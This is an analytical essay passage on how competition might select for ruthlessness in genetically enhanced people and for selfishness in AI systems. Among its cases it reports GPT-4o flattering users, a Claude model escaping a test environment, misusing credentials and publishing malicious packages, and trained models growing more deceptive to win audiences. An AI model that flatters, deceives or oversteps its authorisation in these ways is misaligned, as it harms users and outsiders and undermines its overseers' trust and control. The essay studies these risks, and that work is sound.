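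Gyngell and Douglas are more concerned about children becoming too similar. Most parents want happy children, so many might select for extraversion and against a tendency to depression. Each child might be happier, but people prone to depression may have stronger analytic skills, and groups whose members think differently from one another are better at solving hard problems. Similarly, one variant of the DARC gene protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. If all parents in a country chose protection against whichever disease was more common there, the other could cause a severe epidemic.

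Gyngell and Douglas conclude that states could in principle restrict some genetic choices, even when no single family's choice does noticeable harm, just as they forbid people to burn household waste. *Great minds think different* replies that we must weigh the failures of individual choice against those of state control. It accepts that private choice won't automatically produce an ideal mix of traits. But officials may not know the ideal mix either, and they might use their power to reduce traits they find inconvenient.

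### Would parents choose ruthless children?

Some critics of personality selection predict that parents would use it to make their children more ruthless. Parents might fear that a soft-hearted child would lose out to more ruthless ones, and if a few acted on this fear, others would have more reason to do the same.

Even a few such parents could matter. By the earlier cut-off, 3 standard deviations below today's average kindness, about 1,350 people in a million are ruthless. Suppose a technology let 1% of parents lower their child's expected kindness by 2 standard deviations, with the usual spread around that lower average. About 16% of those children would be ruthless, raising the total to about 2,900 per million. If half of all parents used the same technology to raise their children's kindness by half a standard deviation, the total would still be about 2,360. This would offset only about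 a third of the increase, because nearly all of their children would not have been ruthless anyway.

Selecting among ten embryos would have a far smaller effect. With the modest psychopathy score in the earlier example, it could shift the trait by about 0.22 standard deviations. If 1% of parents used it to get a more ruthless child, they would add about 14 ruthless people per million.

Defenders of reprogenetics answer that few parents would want a callous child, because parents have to live with their children and a son who exploits strangers may exploit his mother too. Parents who chose such a son would be among the first to suffer, whereas many of the harms of choosing a taller son fall on other people.

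Surveys of what parents would select give this reply some support. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues surveyed 1,467 Americans for *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*. Participants were more willing to test embryos for medical conditions such as heart disease, but over half also supported testing for non-medical traits such as antisocial behaviour or low intelligence. They presumably wanted to select against antisocial behaviour, although the same test could be used to select for it.

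Kindness does not seem to be a priority, however. In a 2024 survey summarised by Harvard Medical School, which covered twelve traits, people most approved of screening for intelligence, while height ranked sixth and agreeableness eighth. People may approve of a choice without wanting to make it themselves, but Prospect's *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence* (2023) reports that more than four in ten Americans would select an embryo to raise the child's chance of getting into a top school by 2%.

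Americans have been much less enthusiastic about editing genes than about choosing embryos. In polls that the National Academies collected, only 11% of respondents in 2016 thought it should be legal to change unborn babies' genes to improve their intelligence or physical characteristics. But answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 1986, 44% approved of scientists changing human cells to improve the intelligence that children would inherit.

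These results don't show how many parents would deliberately choose a ruthless child, but they suggest that the more common danger is parents ignoring kindness when they select. If parents select only for intelligence, the effect on kindness depends on the genetic correlation between the two traits.

Another reply is that children and society would push back. *The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay that proposes a broad right for parents to choose their children's genomes, relies on children's later testimony. If many people with a chosen trait grow up wishing they didn't have it, future parents can avoid it. Because this requires children to be able to speak up, the essay would allow states to ban changes that prevented a child from communicating, including extreme obedience. But children's later testimony is a poor guide to ruthlessness, because a successful ruthless adult may have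 nothing to complain about, and society would have to listen to the people that adult had harmed.

Under the essay's proposal, states could also ban parents from choosing the most dangerous personalities, such as a child more disagreeable than all but one person in a billion and less conscientious than all but one in 600. Parents could still choose a child who is one in 40 for disagreeableness and one in six for lack of conscientiousness, since that profile might go with creative genius. One in 40 is about 2 standard deviations from the mean, the same size as the shift described above that more than doubled the number of ruthless people, although disagreeableness and ruthlessness are not quite the same trait. Parents who wanted an effective ruthless child would also probably choose low agreeableness and high conscientiousness, a combination the example of a ban doesn't cover.

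Defenders also argue that a ruthless enhanced person would not gain a large lead, because others of similar ability would be watching and nobody can redesign their own brain repeatedly to get further ahead. This is a strong argument against the fear that one enhanced genius could seize control. It is weaker against the concern that a slightly more ruthless candidate will win a promotion, since a small lead can be enough for that.

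### Clinics, borders and rival states

Some supporters of parental freedom prefer professional norms to bans. Clinics could agree not to aim for a son over seven feet tall or a child with very little empathy. Determined parents might still find a clinic that ignored the agreement, but they would probably have to travel further and pay more. An imperfect norm could slow a height race considerably, since most of the damage comes from many families joining in. It would work less well against ruthlessness, because 1% of parents could do most of the damage.

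Professional norms can constrain doctors. The National Academies point out that courts judge malpractice cases against professional guidelines, and that insurers can make doctors unwilling to offer certain services. But once American regulators have approved a product for one purpose, doctors may generally use it for others. Doctors could therefore use a treatment for a severe psychiatric condition to adjust an ordinary child's temperament, unless regulators or lawmakers prevented it.

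Parents can also go abroad, and *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* gives the example of sex selection. A country where few parents prefer sons may be able to allow it without harm, but wealthy parents from countries with a strong preference for sons can travel there to use it. Protecting people genetically from an environmental danger can also reduce the incentive to remove the danger. If parents chose thick-skinned children so that they could survive brutal schools, the schools would have less reason to become kinder.

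States might face the same pressure as parents. Metzl, in *The designer baby debate could start a war*, imagines a country that bans enhancement while others allow it. Enforcing the ban could require genetic tests for people entering the country and pregnancy tests for women. Officials could rarely prove that a genome had been changed unless they had a record of the original. The government could keep the ban and accept the disadvantages. It could hold a referendum and adopt enhancement too, after talented citizens had left and generals had begun to worry about enhanced enemy soldiers. Or it could try to stop the other countries through treaties, sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

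Metzl thinks competition will almost certainly push humanity into genetic engineering, because competition has driven evolution for nearly four billion years. He is too confident, since states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that gave them an advantage. But the incentives he describes are real, and a treaty limiting genetic engineering would need many countries to agree to it even though they would benefit from leaving.

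Rivalry between states wouldn't necessarily favour ruthless citizens. A government that wants better engineers has reason to promote intelligence, and one that wants reliable soldiers may value courage, loyalty or obedience, since ruthless soldiers might turn on their commanders. But obedience could be just as dangerous as ruthlessness if those in power were ruthless, because obedient subordinates would be less likely to refuse cruel orders, as kind ones sometimes do.

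### Who rises among adults

Even if parents never selected for personality, ruthless values could spread through the people who gain power. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 independent samples to test whether people with psychopathic tendencies become leaders and lead well. These tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative one with being an effective leader, and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership, a style that inspires followers. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, whereas women gained little or no such advantage and received worse ratings for effectiveness.

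Landay and Harms explained the results in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Psychopathic traits include boldness, so a moderate level may help leaders make hard decisions, but too much makes them reckless and unpleasant. They concluded that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations fail to screen out dangerous men.

A weak correlation between ruthlessness and success in reaching high positions can matter more among the most successful people than among those of average success. Suppose that both traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.1. If 1,350 people per million are extremely ruthless, the rate would be about 3,000 per million among the most successful 1% and about 4,400 per million among the most successful one in 10,000. These figures are too high if extreme ruthlessness stops being useful, as the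 evidence on moderate levels suggests.

The kind of leadership also matters. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that psychopathy in the 2019 analysis correlated with how many leadership positions people had held, but not with their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. People high in psychopathy may be better at persuading a hiring committee than at earning their colleagues' respect.

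Studies that measure personality and rank at the same time can't show which came first, since power may make people less pleasant. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, avoided this problem by following former students from three American universities. In their main sample of 457 people, they compared personality at university with power at work an average of 14 years later. Extraverts had gained more power. Disagreeable people had gained neither more nor less than others, even in combative workplaces, and a second study of 214 people gave the same result.

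Two opposing effects seemed to explain this. Disagreeable people intimidated others, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous, which held them back. An enhanced person who could intimidate rivals while appearing generous to everyone else might gain power without being held back. This is conjecture, but it is more plausible given the finding that intelligence goes with charm and manipulation among people with psychopathic traits. Anderson and colleagues measured ordinary disagreeableness, and a charming manipulator might not score very high on it.

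Research on other dark traits is also mixed. *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective, and that extraversion explained why they rose. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports that, in data from over half a million participants, Machiavellian leaders tended to create toxic workplaces, but organisations neither rewarded nor penalised them consistently. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a recent review, warns that most studies of dark traits at work use self-report questionnaires given at a single point in time.

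The evidence therefore suggests that ruthless people have a small advantage in getting some positions, and often have none. It is less informative about the most powerful positions, because Anderson and colleagues followed graduates in ordinary careers. That limit matters because a few heads of government and founders of large companies can affect far more people than all of those graduates together.

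### What competition does to conduct

Competition can make ruthless behaviour more common without promoting ruthless people. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. Shleifer assumes that business owners value ethical behaviour but are less willing to pay for it when their income falls.

Suppose a shoemaker sells 10,000 pairs a year at $10 each. Making a pair costs $8 with adult workers and $7 with children. By employing adults, the owner earns $20,000 instead of $30,000, a third less. A rival then hires children and cuts the price to $8.50. If the first owner matches that price and still sells 10,000 pairs, employing adults brings in a profit of $5,000 instead of $15,000, two thirds less. If the price falls below $8, the owner must hire children, cut costs some other way or eventually close.

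The owner hasn't become greedier, but if scrupulous owners go out of business and the others stay, selection has also taken place. Shleifer gives a clear example from government. In some countries, senior officials sell posts that let their holders collect bribes. Honest candidates can't earn back the price, so the corrupt ones get the posts.

Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem, because in the short run most of them want cheaper shoes. Moral pressure works better on a company like Nike, whose famous brand gives it profits to spare. A well-known fertility clinic could afford to turn away parents who wanted a callous child, but one on the edge of bankruptcy might not be able to.

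But Shleifer also argues that competition makes societies richer, and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour, both as customers and through government enforcement. Drawing on work by Benjamin Friedman, he adds that people's moral views tend to become less tribal and more inclusive as they grow richer. He concludes that competition is likely to promote ethical behaviour in the long run. For enhanced people, this would depend on who received the extra income, because a factory owner who is losing money can't use other people's income to pay for ethical behaviour.

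*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) challenges the view that competition generally erodes suppliers' ethics. In its model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences. But it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, which might therefore need protection. This would be worrying for benevolence, because competition would put the most pressure on those doing the most good.

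The largest experimental test found that competition had a small harmful effect on moral behavior. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 45 online experiments, designed by different research teams, that compared competing and non-competing groups across 18,123 participants. In one experiment, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competing group could also win £0.70 for reporting more than a random rival, so they had more to gain by lying. In another, participants did a dull task on a screen and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competing group, the best of 25 at the task won £10.

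Across all the designs, competition lowered moral behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave less morally than a randomly chosen person who wasn't competing about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The results varied a lot between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would make people behave slightly better in about 30% of such experiments. The evidence of harm was weaker in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

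These participants competed with strangers for a few minutes and for small sums. Over a career, people have decades to form habits and much more to gain by cheating, but they also have a reputation to protect. The experiments could not show who would rise to power, or whether years of competition would change what people care about.

### Which pressures enhancement would strengthen

Businesses already lose customers to less scrupulous rivals, bold people have some advantage in getting leadership posts, and parents pay tutors to put their children ahead. Enhancement would probably intensify competition between families most directly, because a genetic gain, unlike a tutor's lessons, can pass to grandchildren. That competition might still benefit everyone if it produced capable people who used their talents well.

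The effect of enhancement on competition between adults would depend on how many people had access. If only a few did, they might earn so much that they could easily afford to behave well, but others would find it hard to compete with or punish them. If most people were enhanced, they would face rivals of equal ability, and profits in many professions might fall again. Society would also be richer and could pay for better courts and inspectors. Shleifer's argument therefore doesn't show that wider access would make enhanced people more ruthless.

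Ruthless parents today can set a bad example, but they can't choose their children's temperament, and the children may still grow up kind. If technology could shift personality by 2 standard deviations, a small minority of parents could change the number of ruthless people more than the small average effects in the leadership studies and competition experiments would suggest. Embryo selection with present scores is far weaker than that.

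## What selects among AI systems and what is passed on

Parents who choose an embryo make one genetic choice per child and then wait about twenty years to see how the child turns out. An AI developer can train several candidate models, test them all, release the best one and start on its successor within months. Customers then choose among the released models, and their combined choices determine which models spread. Hendrycks argues that these choices by developers and customers amount to natural selection, and that the models that spread will be selfish.

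### Hendrycks's three premises

Hendrycks starts from the claim that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential success. He expects many different AI agents instead of one, because companies and armies want systems adapted to their own tasks and a varied group usually makes better decisions than a single model. Successors resemble their predecessors even when developers train them from scratch, since developers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked. Some models also spread more than others.

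This premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish much. Hendrycks lists car designs and musical genres among the things that meet the same conditions, and nobody expects either to take control of society. He replies that AI systems, unlike cars, are increasingly agents.

The next premise is that selection among AI systems will be intense. Hendrycks expects these systems to adapt quickly, come in many different kinds and compete heavily. Anyone who denies the premise, he writes, has to argue the opposite on all three points. In his illustration, a company checks its AI's advertising plans carefully at first. After a year without mistakes, it stops checking, gives the system a vaguer goal and lets it use a bank account. Competitors that keep human checks fall behind.

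He adds that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems taught themselves, which made them far more capable and much harder to understand. This change is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition erodes benevolence, because Deep Blue had no benevolence to begin with.

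The last premise is that intense selection favours selfish traits. Hendrycks compares an agent whose owner tells it never to break the law with one whose owner tells it not to get caught. Suppose each does 50 equally profitable tasks, and the second agent doubles its earnings on one of them by breaking the law. It then earns 2% more overall. If owners copy agents in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of lawbreakers to law-abiding agents doubles every 35 rounds. But if one breach in ten leads to a fine ten times as large as the gain, the advantage disappears. Hendrycks's premise therefore depends on how well the authorities detect and punish lawbreaking by AI agents.

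Hendrycks's argument also depends on a very broad definition of selfishness. An AI counts as selfish if it does a job so well that people lose their work, or if it is so charming that users object to its removal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Such traits may reduce human control, but a thoroughly benevolent system could have any of them. Selection could therefore favour selfishness in this sense without favouring readiness to harm, deceive or exploit people.

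### Why human altruism might not extend to AI

Competition also produced human kindness, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms could make AI systems kind to people. He thinks most of these mechanisms would fail or make matters worse.

Reciprocity would lead AIs to cooperate with people only while people have something to offer in return. Humans cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and a far more capable AI might gain as little from us as we do from ravens. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour other AIs, since people are much more closely related to cows than to any machine. Competition between groups encourages kindness within a group and hostility towards outsiders, as among chimpanzees, and a group of AIs would include humans only if they made it more effective.

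Hendrycks argues that a very intelligent system's moral reasoning would protect us from harm only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the system acts on them. A utilitarian AI might conclude that machines could produce more happiness than humans from the same space and energy. He has more hope for well-designed incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and coalitions of cooperative AIs that restrain the others.

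Kinship is less of a problem between enhanced and unenhanced people, but reciprocity could fail there too if the enhanced no longer needed anyone else's work.

However, an AI system can gain from helping us even if it is neither our relative nor our equal. As long as people decide which models to copy, helping people is one of the main ways a model can spread. How much this favors helpful models depends on how freely people can decide.

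### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a minimum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures one way in which a process can resemble or differ from typical evolution in the wild. The differences are large for AI:

| Measure | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development in 2026 |
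|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Small random mutations and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them large |
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact for weights, loose for methods |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From earlier models, rivals and published research |
| Role of an individual's own traits | Large | Smaller where brand and distribution matter |
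| Effect of small changes | Usually small, so populations improve gradually | Less important, because designers can make leaps |
| Separate reproductive cells | Present in most animals | Loosely comparable to the stored weights that developers build from |
| Guidance by intelligent agents | None | Extensive |

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is whether selection is guided. In their view, Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding when he argues that AI will evolve. He then uses a narrower definition, blind selection in which nobody chooses the survivors, to predict that AI will be selfish.

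People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. Breeders kill aggressive animals or stop them from reproducing, so aggression lowers a dog's reproductive success just as slowness lowers a gazelle's. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this standard AI systems are more domesticated than cats, most of which choose their own mates. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release as GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

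Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently. Boudry and Friederich conclude only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that a developer who selects for gentleness may lose customers to one who doesn't, so developers select whatever keeps them competitive. He concludes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not useful here, because nearly all commercial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

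Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries in which competition did not prevent greater safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. These cases show that competition can favour safety when customers or regulators insist on it. But an unsafe airline endangers its own customers, whereas an AI system can harm people other than the customer. For example, a firm that uses AI to mislead pensioners may be satisfied with the product.

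The philosophers also acknowledge that engineers can list the ways a reactor fails, whereas an AI system that does many kinds of work can go wrong in many ways, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They deny that either problem creates selection for selfishness. They argue that wide use brings more kinds of testing, and that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes. Some of the potatoes those farmers bred turned out to be poisonous, though, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Darwin, whom they quote on this subject, wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". The same limit applies to AI developers, who can reward apparent honesty and get a model that is good at appearing honest.

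A selfish model that understood the selection process could also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that a Darwinian account would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers responding. They are right that hiding a trait doesn't explain its origin. But the first traces of selfishness could come from a badly chosen training reward or from human writing, and selection could then spread them if developers failed to notice. Competition might make this more likely by leaving developers less time to look.

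### When the breeder loses control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, that of AI systems that have "gone feral" and copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing power and money. Selection would probably favour those that sought power and resisted being switched off. Someone might set up such a contest deliberately. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army that breeds robot soldiers by letting millions of them fight for control of a factory, which the winners then use to reproduce.

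Even then, they argue, intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This is plausible, but it offers people little protection, because a machine would design its successors for its own purposes, which might not include human welfare.

People still decide which AI systems to build, but they increasingly depend on current models to build them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) cites a METR estimate that AI had made this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

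Enhanced people are feral in this technical sense from the start. Parents and clinics choose some of their genes, but as adults they choose their own partners and decide whether to have children. No decent society would take those decisions away from them. So the domestication reply, if it works, is a reason for optimism about AI that doesn't apply to enhanced humans.

### Who selects, and for what

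How competition affects AI systems' values may depend on who selects the systems. Several groups influence which systems spread, and they want different things.

| Selector | Chooses among | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Answers and actions during training | Whatever receives a high score |
| Developers' evaluations | Candidate models | Ability, and passing safety tests |
| Users | Answers and chatbots | Useful, quick and pleasant replies |
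| Business buyers | Competing products | Finished work, low prices, few refusals |
| Militaries | Weapons, planning and surveillance systems | Effectiveness and obedience |

Training rewards differ slightly from the others because they change a model instead of choosing between models. In Price equation terms, they cause transmission change within a lineage. Selection happens when a developer tests several candidates and releases one, or when customers switch from one company's model to another's. The two processes interact, since a developer that is losing customers can change the rewards for its next model.

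A product launch shows what buyers want. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better coding and reasoning, up to 30% faster output and a lower price. It also has a section on safety and alignment, so Anthropic evidently thinks some readers care about this. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

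Buyers' wishes and safety conflict most obviously over refusals. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic maintains its safeguards are as strong as before. Anthropic may well be right, because safeguards often block harmless requests by mistake. But customers who dislike refusals would reward a developer for removing useful safeguards as well as useless ones.

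Some users want help causing harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and influence operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals who are excluded may move to a more compliant model. They probably affect the whole market only slightly, because most customers aren't criminals, but a government that wants mass surveillance is a much bigger customer.

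Militaries have reason to want AI systems, like soldiers, to be obedient as well as effective. If an AI weapon had something like a conscience and refused an unlawful order, an army could easily treat the refusal as a defect, although a law-abiding army might require such refusals.

### What passes from one model to the next

A successor can inherit traits from an earlier model in several ways. If developers continue training from the existing weights, the successor starts with nearly everything the earlier model learned, including habits that nobody has noticed. If they start with new weights but keep the old methods, the same mistakes in the training rewards can produce the same faults.

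A model's outputs can also pass its traits to other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. A developer can similarly distil a rival's model by training its own on that model's answers. The new model may then pick up some of the rival model's traits along with its skills, without copying any of its weights.

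Traits can even spread through public writing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, would readily behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The personality spread because it was memorable, although nobody at those companies wanted it to. Developers now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent such behavior.

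Human genes can't move between unrelated living adults in this way, although ideas and habits can. A ruthless person might inspire imitators, but they would keep their own temperaments. Among AI systems, either a useful improvement in honesty or a fault could spread through the industry within months.

### The model that flattered its users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows several of these selectors at work. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

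OpenAI traced the change to a combination of adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.69 to 0.63. If they make up more than 25%, the flattering answer does, and training moves the model toward flattery even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

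The later checks didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the flattering model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to consider blocking releases over behaviour problems.

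Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that AI systems would spread by telling people what they wanted to hear, and both training and user tests favoured that behaviour. But Boudry and Friederich could respond that the developer, like a breeder, noticed an unwanted trait and removed it within days. The correction was fast largely because the flattery was so obvious. A model that flattered people only slightly more than its predecessor might have pleased users just as reliably without anyone demanding its withdrawal.

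Flattery also differs from ruthlessness. A sycophantic model may harm users by encouraging their worst ideas without being willing to exploit them. The episode shows that competition for approval can erode honesty, which benevolence often requires, but not that it produces malice.

### Models that broke into real systems

The Claude incidents of 2026 involved more serious harm. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, in which they had to retrieve a secret piece of data, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access.

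Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service and registered on PyPI, the public repository that most people use to install Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

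Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identified two faults: a bias toward interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and a reckless determination to finish the task.

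An internal research model of similar ability instead stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

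Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they did. These cases therefore fit Hendrycks's concern about weak constraints better than his forecast of selfish, power-seeking agents. Customers value a model that keeps trying until it succeeds, but that persistence is dangerous when the model can succeed only by harming someone.

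It is less clear that training selected for this. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of its training runs, but this reasoning didn't become more frequent as training went on, so the company doubts that the rewards directly encouraged it. Anthropic found no single root cause. A search of about 481 million of its transcripts found no other cases as serious as these four break-ins, but the search did not cover tests run by others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

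When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.2, released in November, also seems to have improved. Pogorelec reports that it was less prone to break out of its sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from outside systems. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

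Mythos 5.2 is the best evidence here for the domestication reply. It was more capable than its predecessors and also less inclined to break out, so capability and that inclination don't have to rise together. Anthropic had also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which suggests that deliberate correction contributed to the improvement.

But Mythos 5 was an outlier even among Claude models, and an improvement after an unusually bad result is not a long-term trend. Even a low rate of escape could matter at scale. If a model broke out of its limits in 1% of such situations, and 10,000 agents each faced one, about 100 would break out. Good results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested.

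The company had commercial reasons to correct this fault, since businesses don't want an agent that exposes them to lawsuits by breaking into other companies. We know less about what would happen if a fault helped the customer and hurt only outsiders, because neither the GPT-4o case nor the Claude cases tested that.

### Institutions that drift while models obey

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every AI system did what its owner asked, people could lose control of their future, because the companies and states that use the systems would keep competing.

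They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on human work. Labour earns about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have to please people who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines replaced these people, firms and governments would have less reason to care what they wanted.

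An insurance company's human staff might sometimes bend a rule to help a grieving family. If a rival replaces its own staff with AI systems that follow the rules exactly, it pays out less and cuts its prices. Customers move to the rival, and the first company has to copy it. The industry has then lost the people whose kindness used to affect its decisions, even though none of the AI systems is ruthless or disobeys anyone.

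The same could happen in government, with worse results. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler has to take that possibility into account. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would appeal to governments partly because they don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. Obedience makes a model safe for its owner but could remove this protection for everyone else, so selecting for docile AI systems wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse.

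One institution also cannot easily repair another. If machines took most jobs, the state could tax their owners and give everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often have less need to listen to citizens. The comparison suggests that the state might listen less, but not that it must, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

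*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People might also notice the change and resist it, for example by requiring human judges and officers even where machines are cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to face constant pressure from rival firms and states that don't follow them.

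Enhanced workers could also displace other people from skilled jobs, and a state that relied on them might neglect everyone else. But that state would still depend on people who paid taxes, had families and could refuse orders. If obedient AI systems did the same work, a ruler might need the consent of very few people, enhanced or not.

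## What happens when AI systems compete in experiments

When GPT-4o flattered its users and Claude models broke into real companies' systems, their developers had commercial reasons to correct these faults. Experiments can test a harder case, in which a model wins customers by misleading them and nobody intervenes. Researchers can also let populations of AI agents compete over many generations, which would take centuries with people.

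### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o mini played the audience, taking on 20 personalities.

In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, the model writes two pitches for the same product, setting out its reasoning before each, and the simulated customers vote between them. The researchers then discard the losing pitch and train the model to be more likely to produce the winning one and the reasoning that led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches, so that it can learn which parts worked. Neither method directly rewards lying, and the researchers instructed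 the models to be truthful.

El and Zou then set each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
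| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, and it nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. But deception and success didn't always rise together. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches.

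Other undesirable content also increased. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama, and both models' posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

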